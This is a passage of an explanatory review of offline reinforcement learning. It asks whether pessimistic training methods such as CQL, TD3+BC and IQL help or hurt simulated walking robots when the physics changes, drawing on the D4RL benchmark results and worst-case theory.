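# Does pessimism make offline policies more or less robust to changed physics?

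## Offline learning, pessimism and changes in physics

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called the policy, from a fixed set of recorded experience, without letting it try anything out while it learns. This suits fields such as robotics and medicine, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, but the records contain only the outcomes of actions that somebody took. Most offline methods therefore include some form of pessimism, a training rule that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data or keeps the policy away from them. Researchers disagree about how this pessimism affects a policy when the physics differs from that in the recordings.

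Suppose engineers train a policy for a simulated two-legged robot using only a log of a million time steps in which an earlier controller walked the robot forward. The new policy walks well until a knee motor weakens and delivers only 60 percent of the commanded torque. The policy issues the same commands as before, but the leg swings short, the foot lands late, and within a few strides the robot is in a posture that the log hardly contains. Pessimism might help here because it has kept the policy to movements that worked well in the log. It might also hurt if the log doesn't show how to recover from a stumble, or it might matter less than which data the engineers recorded. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) tested a similar case. Simulated robots learned forward walking from logged data, and the experimenters then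 disturbed their actions, either at random or in whatever way did the most harm.

### Why learning from a log overrates untried actions

The robot's task is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP). Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $T(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability of the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution of starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For the robot, the state consists of joint angles and velocities, the action is a set of motor commands, and the reward is mostly forward speed. $T$ depends on gravity, friction, mass and motor strength. Nominal physics is the $T$ that produced the log, and changed physics is any other $T$ under which the policy is tested.

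A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Its return is the sum of rewards that it collects, with later rewards discounted:

$$J_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the randomness in the policy and in $T$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Researchers usually evaluate walking robots by the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on, and the state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over actions drawn from $\pi$.

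The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. The behavior policy $\pi_\beta$ is whatever chose the actions in the dataset, which may be one controller, several, or a person with a joystick. Coverage is the range of states and actions in the dataset. A state or action is out-of-distribution if it is outside that range or barely inside it.

Q-learning, one of the standard ways to learn from such transitions, fits a neural network $Q$ so that each logged pair satisfies

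$$Q(s,a) \approx r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The right-hand side is the target, which adds the reward just received to the value of the best next action. To find that action, the algorithm searches over every action $a'$, logged or not, and the network's values for unlogged actions are extrapolations. Suppose twenty unlogged actions in a state are all truly worth 80, but the network's estimates for them range from 50 to 130. The maximum picks 130. That error enters the target for the preceding state, where the maximum picks up further errors, and the overestimates spread to earlier and earlier states in the log. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named this extrapolation error. An online agent corrects such errors by trying the overrated action and observing the result, which an offline learner cannot do.

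*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong online algorithm that trains a separate policy to maximize $Q$, did far worse than plain imitation when both learned from the same fixed logs. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, SAC scored −4.3 on one running task and 0.8 on a hopping task, while imitation scored 36.1 and 29.0. The paper also notes that during training only the actions can fall outside the log, because every state that enters a target comes from it. At test time, the policy may also reach states that the log lacks.

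### Four ways to learn from the same log

Behavior cloning (BC) avoids the problem by ignoring value altogether. It is supervised learning, with states as inputs and logged actions as the correct answers:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[(\pi(s)-a)^2\right]$$

The expression $(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}$ means that training draws state-action pairs from the dataset. The formula does not include rewards, so BC copies good and bad logged actions alike, and its quality depends on the policy that collected the data. BC is the baseline below for pessimistic methods, which also use rewards.

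Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the two ingredients together in one line. Their method, TD3+BC, starts from TD3, an online algorithm that trains two Q-networks and uses the smaller estimate, and adds the cloning error to the policy's objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\, Q(s,a_\pi) - (a_\pi-a)^2\Big], \qquad a_\pi = \pi(s), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i}|Q(s_i,a_i)|}$$

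Here $a_\pi$ is the action that the policy chooses and $a$ is the logged action. The first term favors actions with high $Q$ values, and the second penalizes squared distance from the logged action. Dividing by the average magnitude of $Q$ over $N$ transitions keeps the balance between the terms the same regardless of the scale of a task's rewards. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets that balance, and Fujimoto and Gu used 2.5.

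For a single logged action, the policy's best choice is $\lambda/2$ times the slope of $Q$ away from that action. If $Q$ climbs by 10 percent of its average size per unit of motor command, then with $\alpha = 2.5$ the policy moves 0.125 units away from the log, on a scale from −1 to 1. A falsely high $Q$ value far from the logged action therefore has little effect on the policy unless $Q$ rises steeply towards it. In their tests, performance on some tasks began to fall at $\alpha = 1$, where imitation dominates, and also at $\alpha = 4$, where $Q$ does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the formula as a teaching example of the central trade-off in offline learning.

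Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, leaves the policy free and changes $Q$ itself. Its best-known version solves

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - \hat{\mathcal{B}}^{\pi_k}\hat{Q}^k(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

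The last term is the ordinary Bellman error, the squared gap between $Q$ and its target $\hat{\mathcal{B}}^{\pi_k}\hat{Q}^k$. The target is the reward plus the discounted value that $\hat{Q}^k$, the Q-function from the previous round of training, assigns to the next step under the current policy $\pi_k$. The bracket after $\alpha$, the pessimistic part, takes the log-sum-exp of $Q$ over all possible actions, a soft version of the maximum, and subtracts the average $Q$ of the logged actions, whose frequencies are $\hat\pi_\beta$. Minimizing the bracket lowers the Q-values that are currently high and raises those of the logged actions.

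Suppose a state offers three actions with current Q-values of 2, 2 and 4, and the log contains only the first. Differentiating the bracket gives an upward push of 0.89 on the first action and downward pushes of 0.11 on the second and 0.79 on the third, so most of the downward push falls on the unlogged action with the higher Q-value. The pushes cancel when the log contains the actions in the same proportions as the soft maximum weights them.

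A larger $\alpha$ means more pessimism in CQL, which is the reverse of its meaning in TD3+BC. For continuous motor commands Kumar and colleagues let an automatic procedure tune it during training. They also prove, for a close variant of the objective, that the learned policy is the one that maximizes return in the model implied by the log, minus $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times a penalty for departing from $\hat\pi_\beta$:

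$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

A policy that copies the log incurs no penalty. In a given state, the penalty is 1 for a policy that always takes an action logged half the time there, and 9 for one that always takes an action logged a tenth of the time. The penalty on $Q$ thus works as a constraint on the policy. The paper's other main result is that, with $\alpha$ large enough, the policy's estimated value lies below its true value under the physics that produced the log. The proof does not take a worst case over an uncertainty set, the collection of alternative models that robust methods plan against.

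Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an unlogged action at all. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train three functions, each on logged actions only. The first is a state value $V$, which they fit with an asymmetric squared error:

$$\min_V\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L_2^\tau\left(Q(s,a)-V(s)\right)\right], \qquad L_2^\tau(u) = \left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\right|u^2$$

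The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise, so the loss weights errors by $\tau$ where $Q$ exceeds $V$ and by $1-\tau$ elsewhere. The solution is the $\tau$-expectile, which is related to the quantile. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is the mean, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best action logged for that state. If a state has two equally common logged actions, worth 0 and 1, then $V$ equals $\tau$.

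The second function is $Q$, which IQL fits by plain squared error to $r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')$. Keeping $V$ and $Q$ apart serves a purpose. An upper expectile taken directly over the targets would also favor transitions that went well by luck, while a plain average over next states removes the luck. IQL thus leans toward the better of the logged actions and remains neutral about chance in the physics. The third function is the policy, which comes from weighted cloning:

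$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\left(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\right)\log\pi(a|s)\right]$$

The advantage, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, is the amount by which an action's value exceeds the state's benchmark. In the two-action example with $\beta = 3$, the better action gets about twenty times the weight of the worse one. At $\beta = 0$ all weights are equal and the method is BC. Lowering $\beta$ keeps the policy nearer to the log, and lowering $\tau$ moves the value estimates from the best logged action toward the typical one. Kostrikov and colleagues used $\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 3$ for walking and running robots, and $\tau = 0.9$ and $\beta = 10$ for mazes in which the learner must join parts of different journeys.

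Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), an older method, appears in several of the later experiments. It trains a generative model of the logged actions and lets the policy choose only among samples from that model. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains that this removes unseen actions from consideration.

Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022), in *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, sort these learners by where the constraint acts, which is on the policy in TD3+BC, on the value function in CQL, and on both in IQL. To test the constraints, they trained an ensemble of models on the logged data to predict the robot's next state, and treated differences between the models' predictions as a sign that an action was unfamiliar. TD3+BC, CQL and IQL mostly chose actions for which the predictions were similar. COMBO, an offline learner that also trains on simulated experience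 from its own learned model, sometimes chose riskier actions. This is evidence that pessimism keeps policies to familiar actions, as intended, while the physics stays fixed.

### The standard walking datasets

Nearly all the experiments in this field use logs from the benchmark that *D4RL* (2020) introduced. Its locomotion tasks use robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, namely HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (a single leg) and Walker2d (a pair of legs). Some studies add the four-legged Ant. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the task as running as fast as possible without falling, for at most 1,000 steps. Each robot has several datasets of different quality. The expert dataset holds a million steps from a fully trained SAC agent, and the medium dataset holds a million steps from an agent whose training was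 stopped early. Medium-expert combines the two in equal parts, for almost two million steps. Medium-replay contains all the data collected while training the medium agent, and random comes from an untrained policy.

"Medium" doesn't correspond to a fixed fraction of expert performance. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network* and *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) both put the medium agent at about a third of the expert's performance, while *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) puts it at about half. *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports returns on Ant of about 4,000 for medium and 6,000 for expert, which is two thirds. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the benchmark's designers and describes the medium agent only as one whose training stopped early, with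 no fraction. The scores that Kostrikov and colleagues collected also suggest that the level varies. BC roughly reproduces the policy it copies, and on the medium logs it scored from 43 to 75 depending on the robot.

| Dataset | BC | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.6 | 48.3 | 44.0 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 52.9 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| Walker2d, medium | 75.3 | 83.7 | 72.5 | 78.3 |
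| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 55.2 | 90.7 | 91.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 52.5 | 98.0 | 105.4 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 107.5 | 110.1 | 108.8 | 109.6 |

On the medium logs, the pessimistic methods score between 0 and 13 points above BC, except for CQL on Walker2d, which scores slightly below it. The large gains come on two of the mixed logs, where BC copies both a half-trained agent and an expert, while the other methods use rewards to tell them apart. These figures are for version v2 of the datasets. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that v0 generally gives lower scores and that some papers compared methods across the two versions. The Hopper score of 29.0 that Kumar and colleagues list for BC is not comparable with the 52.9 here.

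The logs also differ in how many falls they contain. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* lists 1,027 episodes of about 973 steps each in the Hopper expert log, so the robot almost always stays up to the end. The medium-replay log has 2,041 episodes of about 197 steps each, so a learner trained on it sees many falls.

### Changed physics, sensor noise and two ways to keep score

Two kinds of disturbance go under the name of robustness, and they enter the robot's loop at different points. With a true state $s$ and a faulty reading $\hat{s}$ of it, the next state follows one of these rules:

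$$\text{nominal:}\quad s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s, \pi(s))$$
$$\text{sensor noise:}\quad s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s, \pi(\hat{s}))$$
$$\text{changed physics:}\quad s' \sim T'(\cdot \mid s, \pi(s))$$

Sensor noise changes the policy's input but not how the world responds to a given command, so it does harm only by changing the commands the policy issues. Changed physics leaves the readings accurate but changes what the commands achieve. The weak knee is a change in physics: if the motor delivers a fraction $k$ of the command $a$, the new dynamics are $T'(s' \mid s,a) = T(s' \mid s, ka)$. Any fixed disturbance between policy and motor can be written as a change in dynamics in the same way, so experiments on action perturbation count as evidence about changed physics.

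Results about sensor errors often appear in arguments about changed physics. *RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) argues that conservatism can impair robustness, using the example of a CQL policy trained on the medium dataset for Walker2d. Yang and colleagues searched around each normalized sensor reading, up to 0.15 in each direction, for the shift that changed the policy's output most. CQL's value estimates varied sharply between neighboring readings, and its return dropped markedly even under tiny shifts. Adding a training term that smooths the value function repaired much of the damage. This finding concerns how jagged the learned functions are, and it doesn't settle the case of the weak knee, because even a perfectly smooth policy can command too little torque for a motor that has lost 40 percent of its strength.

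Robustness to changed physics can be scored by absolute return, $J_{T'}(\pi)$, which is what the policy earns under the changed physics, or by retained return, $J_{T'}(\pi)/J_T(\pi)$, which is the share of its nominal return that it keeps. The two can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose policy A earns 5,000 with a healthy motor and 2,500 with a weak one, while policy B earns 2,000 and 1,600. B keeps 80 percent of its return and A keeps half, but A still earns more with the weak motor. An operator choosing between them for a robot with a failing motor should pick A. The ratio is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which training rule produces less sensitivity to physics, but it can make weak policies look robust. A robot that stood still and collected a small reward for staying upright might retain all of its return.

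The choice matters for comparing pessimistic methods with BC because they often start from different nominal levels, as the medium-expert rows of the table show. A ratio of normalized scores also differs from retained return. If a random policy earns 1,000, then B's fall from 2,000 to 1,600 is a 20 percent loss in raw return but a 40 percent loss in normalized score, because normalizing subtracts the random policy's 1,000 from both figures.

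Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy for ten episodes in unchanged physics and compared the worst episode with the mean. The gap was typically small for online TD3 but surprisingly large for every offline method they tried, including TD3+BC. They hypothesize that the offline policies generalize poorly to states missing from the dataset. Some offline policies therefore perform poorly in some episodes even when the physics is unchanged, so a drop in return after the motor weakens counts as an effect of the physics only if it is larger than this ordinary variation.

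## The view that pessimism protects a policy

Researchers who expect pessimism to help under changed physics argue that a policy trained to avoid untried actions takes fewer risks, so unexpected conditions at test time should hurt its performance less. The theory of planning under uncertainty includes a formal version of this argument, and experiments in which robots learned from deliberately wrong rewards provide some unexpected support for it.

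### Planning against the worst model

A robust MDP is a decision problem that scores each policy by its return under the worst model in a stated set, which is called the uncertainty set. A model here is one possible combination of the reward $r$ and the transition rule $T$. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write the aim of pessimistic learning in this form:

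$$\max_\pi\; \min_{m \in \mathfrak{M}_{\mathcal{D}}}\; J(\pi, m)$$

Here $J(\pi,m)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$. The inner minimum finds the model in which a given policy has the lowest return, and the outer maximum picks the policy whose lowest return is highest. The uncertainty set $\mathfrak{M}_{\mathcal{D}}$ contains the plausible models that agree with the dataset wherever the dataset has entries. If a torque applied in a particular posture always moved the knee by ten degrees in the log, it does so in every model in the set. The models may predict different movements for a torque that nobody tried in that posture.

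The inner minimum gives each policy a lower bound on its return. If the worst model in the set yields a return of 1,500, the policy earns at least 1,500 in every model in the set, including the real world if the set contains it. A learner that optimizes for a single fitted model has no such bound. The bound is guaranteed to hold after a knee motor weakens only if the set also contains the weakened robot.

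Ni and colleagues work out the set for learners that take the maximum in the Q-learning target over logged actions only:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')$$

They show that this update, once it settles, solves a robust MDP with a particular uncertainty set. On logged state-action pairs, every model in the set matches the frequencies in the data. On unlogged pairs, the reward can follow any distribution between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, the lowest and highest rewards possible, and the next state is an artificial state with no exit. The worst case for an unlogged action is therefore the lowest reward at every step forever, a total of $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, or −100 when $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. No logged action can be worth less, so choosing an unlogged one is never better. All models in the set share the same transitions and differ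 only in the rewards of unlogged actions.

Ni and colleagues place BCQ and IQL in this group, along with the related BEAR and EMaQ. The match is exact for IQL only as $\tau$ approaches 1, so IQL is a milder version at the settings Kostrikov and colleagues used. The group doesn't include CQL or TD3+BC, so the worst-case reading has weaker formal support for two of the most common pessimistic methods.

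Model-based learners, which first fit a model of the robot to the log and then train a policy inside it, can use a wider set. Some of them, including RAMBO, admit every model whose predictions stay close to the fitted one on average over the logged data:

$$\mathfrak{M} = \left\{ m \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathrm{div}\left(m(s,a),\, m_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)\right)\right] \le \epsilon \right\}$$

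Here $m_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the model that best fits the log, and div measures the distance between two predictions. If div is total variation distance and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, a model in the set can move up to 5 percent of the probability to other outcomes, on average over the log. Because the limit applies to the average, a model could also be completely wrong on 5 percent of the log and exact on the rest. So these sets do allow some variation in the transitions of logged actions.

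Uehara and Sun's *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) proves that a pessimistic model-based method learns a policy that competes with any policy the data cover, provided the true model is among those the learner considers. The amount of data required grows only polynomially with the complexity of the model class.

Other methods, including MOPO and MOReL, subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward instead of taking an explicit minimum. Ni and colleagues call these methods softly robust and derive the penalty from a game in which an opponent may pick any model but loses $c$ for each unit of divergence from the true one. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the opponent's best move lowers the value of the next state from its mean to roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2c$. Suppose the next state is worth 100 or 60 with equal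 chance, giving a mean of 80 and a variance of 400. If $c$ is 50, the learner values it at about 76. A smaller $c$ gives the opponent more freedom and makes the learner more pessimistic.

A small experiment by Ni and colleagues illustrates the effect of pessimism. An agent makes 100 pulls, choosing between two slot-machine arms each time. The log covers only the first arm, which pays out half the time. Predictions from an ensemble of models fitted to the log differ about ten times more for the unseen arm than for the logged one, so a large enough penalty on this disagreement makes the agent pull the logged arm every time. It gets about 50 payouts however good the other arm is. An agent that maximizes average return over the ensemble tries the unseen arm first and then commits to whichever looks better. It earns slightly less than the pessimistic agent when the unseen arm is worse, and clearly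 more when it is better.

Someone who cares mostly about bad outcomes can read this as support for pessimism. Ni and colleagues conclude the opposite and build a method around averaging, which they report performs on par with leading pessimistic methods over 33 datasets. Neither result involves changed physics. The logged arm gives the same reward in every test, and the robot experiments use the standard D4RL and NeoRL benchmarks, in which the robot's physics are the same at test time as in the log.

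### What the proofs guarantee

The max-min formula defines a goal. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a bound on how far a pessimistic learner's policy can fall short of the best possible one. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step of a task. At each step it estimates the value of every action from the logged data, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$ that is large where there is little data, and picks the action with the highest result. Online algorithms instead add this kind of term, to encourage exploration.

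The penalty addresses a statistical problem that arises even without neural networks. Suppose one action has a true average reward of 1 and appears 100 times in the log, while thirty others have a true average of 0 and appear once each. Each observed reward carries noise with a standard deviation of 1. More than 99 percent of the time, at least one of the thirty has an observed reward above 1, so a learner that picks the highest average nearly always picks a worthless action. Subtracting a penalty of $2/\sqrt{N}$ from each average, where $N$ is the number of times the action appears, lowers the good action to about 0.8. A worthless action then beats it only if its observed reward is above about 2.8, which happens for at least one of the thirty about 7 percent of the time. Jin and colleagues call the underlying problem spurious correlation, since the learner's choice and its errors both come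 from the same log.

Their main theorem holds whenever the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors. The shortfall of the learned policy, compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ over a task of $H$ steps, is then at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The average covers only the states and actions that the best policy would visit, so sparse data elsewhere does no harm. With a countable list of states and actions, the penalty shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many records along the best policy's path halve the bound. The learned policy can also beat the one that collected the data if the log contains the best actions, even among many poor ones.

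Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. It shows that no algorithm can improve on the pessimistic one across all such problems by more than a factor that depends on the number of features, the length of the task and a logarithmic term. They call the learned policy the "best effort" that the dataset permits.

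The theorem assumes only that every logged reward and next state come from the same MDP in which the policy is later judged, a condition Jin and colleagues call compliance. The experimenter may choose the logged actions in any way, even adversarially, and the log need not cover the whole space of states and actions. For the two-legged robot, the guarantee applies while the knee is healthy but no longer applies once the motor weakens. The theorem therefore supports the protective view only indirectly, by showing that pessimism gives a sound policy to start from.

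### Staying upright on the wrong reward

The most surprising evidence for a protective effect comes from Li, Misra and colleagues (2023). *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaced the rewards in standard datasets with wrong ones and trained offline learners on the result. The wrong rewards were zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. In Hopper, the true reward is a bonus for staying up plus forward speed, minus a small penalty for torque, so the reversed reward penalizes the robot for staying up and moving forward.

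They trained about 16,000 policies with five learners, including CQL and IQL. ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic, train the policy against a value estimate that an adversary pushes down. The fifth, the Decision Transformer, is a sequence model that predicts the logged action given a desired return, and it has no pessimistic component. The table shows normalized scores for three of the learners, averaged over ten training runs with 50 test episodes each.

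| Dataset | Learner | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium (BC: 53.3) | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| | IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| | CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Walker2d, medium (BC: 68.1) | ATAC | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| | IQL | 78.4 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| | CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay (BC: 26.7) | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
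| | IQL | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| | CQL | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium (BC: 42.2) | ATAC | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| | IQL | 50.0 | 39.3 | 42.3 | 34.7 |
| | CQL | 57.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |

On the medium Hopper data, ATAC scored higher with every wrong reward than with the right one, and far above BC. With reversed rewards, it kept the robot up for 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 541 for BC and an average of 457 in the logged episodes. On data from an untrained Hopper policy, ATAC kept the robot up for 959 steps with reversed rewards and 79 with true ones.

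Li and colleagues explain this by combining pessimism with a bias in the data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem, whatever rewards $\tilde{r}$ the log contains:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde{r}(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le 0$$

The cost $c$ is 1 for any state-action pair outside the data and 0 for any pair inside, so the constraint forbids the policy from leaving the data at any point in the episode. This incentive to stay inside the data is called the survival instinct.

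The second ingredient is a length bias. A Hopper or Walker2d episode ends when the robot falls, so the longer logged episodes are usually the better ones. Li and colleagues also removed the final transition of each fall from the data with wrong rewards, so the log contains nothing after a bad stumble. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. With reversed rewards, steady hopping might receive −0.5 per step, for a discounted total of −50. A stumble leads to states with no logged continuation, which a fully pessimistic learner values at the minimum, −100. Hopping therefore has the higher value, even though the reward discourages it.

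The failures fit this account. All HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so the data have no length bias, and learners with wrong rewards mostly did about as well as BC. The medium-replay data come from a mixture of policies, which gave learners many ways to stay within the logged data, so they needed the true reward to find a good one.

The evidence is weaker for the methods that most practitioners use. Li and colleagues prove the survival property for ATAC, PSPI, MOPO, MOReL and several others, but not for CQL or IQL, and they did not test TD3+BC. IQL and CQL often kept the robot up only about as long as the policies that produced the data. Removing the final transitions from the data also contributed to CQL's collapse on Walker2d. With the true reward, removing them cut CQL's score on the medium data from 81.4 to 2.1 and IQL's from 78.4 to 39.3, while ATAC's barely changed.

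Pessimism may not be the only source of the effect either. The Decision Transformer, which uses no pessimism, stayed up for about 630 to 640 steps on medium Hopper data under every reward, longer than BC. Li and colleagues also chose the settings for the other four learners by trying up to four combinations per dataset and reward and keeping the one with the best true score, so the true reward still influenced the "wrong reward" results.

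A defender of pessimism can argue that the finding extends to changed physics. A policy with a long-term incentive to stay inside the data should avoid postures from which no logged trajectory continues, so a weak knee would have to disturb the robot more before it fell. Behavior cloning has no such incentive. In a small grid world, Li and colleagues trained the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues on each wrong reward, and it reached the goal every time, while behavior cloning failed.

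The extension to changed physics is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Li and colleagues changed the rewards but not the physics, and they distinguish their work from research on altered dynamics. Their guarantee that the policy rarely leaves the data also relies on the transition probabilities that produced that data.

### Familiar actions as tested actions

The practical case for pessimism, which doesn't depend on worst-case theory, is that it keeps a policy close to actions people have already tried. Every command in a robot's log has already run on the machine, and engineers know what happened, whereas an untried torque might damage a gearbox or throw the robot off balance. A log of medical treatments contains mostly choices that qualified doctors considered acceptable, so a learner that keeps to them is unlikely to recommend something no doctor would. Li and colleagues similarly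 argue that people often intervene during data collection in robotics and healthcare to prevent disasters, so the log leans toward acceptable behavior.

The idea has been stated as a formal result. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay inside the data, then a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, visit only safe states. The policies that collected the data needn't be safe, because engineers can delete the unsafe records afterwards.

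Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a point robot or small car must reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles, and incurs costs for unsafe behavior. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. A policy counted as safe if its total cost stayed within a fixed budget. ATAC met the budget on 9 datasets and PSPI on 6. The best specialized safe-learning method for each dataset, which used all the data and was given the cost limit, did so on 7.

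That is a respectable result for two general-purpose learners and a simple filter, but it is far from the near-certainty that the theorem might suggest. On the four circle-driving datasets, both learners exceeded the budget by factors of about 2.4 to 6. Li and colleagues suspect that safe policies are hard to learn from those datasets, since the specialized methods also struggled there. They used only three training runs per dataset and call the results preliminary.

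These tests also ran under nominal physics, on the same simulated robots that produced the data. The practical argument depends on unchanged physics more directly than the others do, because a log records what a command did on a particular machine in a particular condition. If the knee motor weakens, a familiar command produces an untested movement.

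## The view that pessimism leaves a policy unable to recover

An untested movement can take the robot into a posture that the log doesn't contain. Researchers who expect pessimism to hurt under changed physics argue that pessimistic training teaches the policy to act well in the logged states but not how to return to them. Once changed physics has pushed the robot out of those states, they argue, the policy makes one bad choice after another until the robot falls.

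### From logged states to unfamiliar ones

CQL's penalty, TD3+BC's cloning term and IQL's three functions all use only logged states, so none of these methods trains the policy in states missing from the log.

This gap may do little harm under nominal physics. Levine and colleagues point out that limiting how far a policy departs from the behavior policy also limits how far its visited states depart from the logged ones. The limit on visited states assumes a fixed transition rule $T$. A perfect copy of the behavior policy visits the same states as the original, on average, if the knee is healthy, but it visits different states if the knee is weak, because its commands now move the leg differently.

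Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, call this the out-of-distribution state issue. It arises whenever some state $s$ satisfies

$$d^{\pi}_{T'}(s) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad d_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = 0$$

Here $d^{\pi}_{T'}$ is how often policy $\pi$ visits each state in the test environment, and $d_{\mathcal{D}}$ is how often each state appears in the log. Mao and colleagues list three causes: the policy may choose an unlogged action, chance may produce an unusual starting state or transition, or something outside, such as wind or a person, may disturb the robot. Changed physics resembles an outside disturbance, except that a gust passes while a weak motor affects every step.

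Training doesn't cover these states, so Mao and colleagues expect the policy to act uncontrollably there and drift further from the data over time. Kumar and colleagues call the problem "state distribution shift at test time". Most of these methods run only the policy network at test time, so even a cautious Q-function can't correct the policy's actions in unfamiliar states.

To show that the problem occurs in practice, Mao and colleagues plotted the states that trained policies visited on the HalfCheetah medium-expert task. They estimated each state's value by training TD3 online until it stopped improving. CQL and TD3+BC both reached states outside the log with extremely low values. This is only one dataset, and Mao and colleagues used it to motivate their own method. Both learners score about 91 on it in the benchmark table above, which suggests that visits to those states were rare or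 brief while the physics stayed the same.

### How one mistake leads to others

The theory of imitation learning explains why a small deviation might grow. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned policy's errors compound, with a bound on its losses that grows with the square of the task's length. Levine and colleagues use a version of this result as a warning for offline learning. They make the generous assumption that every logged state comes with the optimal action. The trained policy then picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in states like the logged ones. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes $\ell(\pi)$ is

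$$\ell(\pi) \le C + H^2\epsilon$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the learner can instead gather states by following its own policy, and receives the optimal action for each, the bound falls to

$$\ell(\pi) \le C + H\epsilon$$

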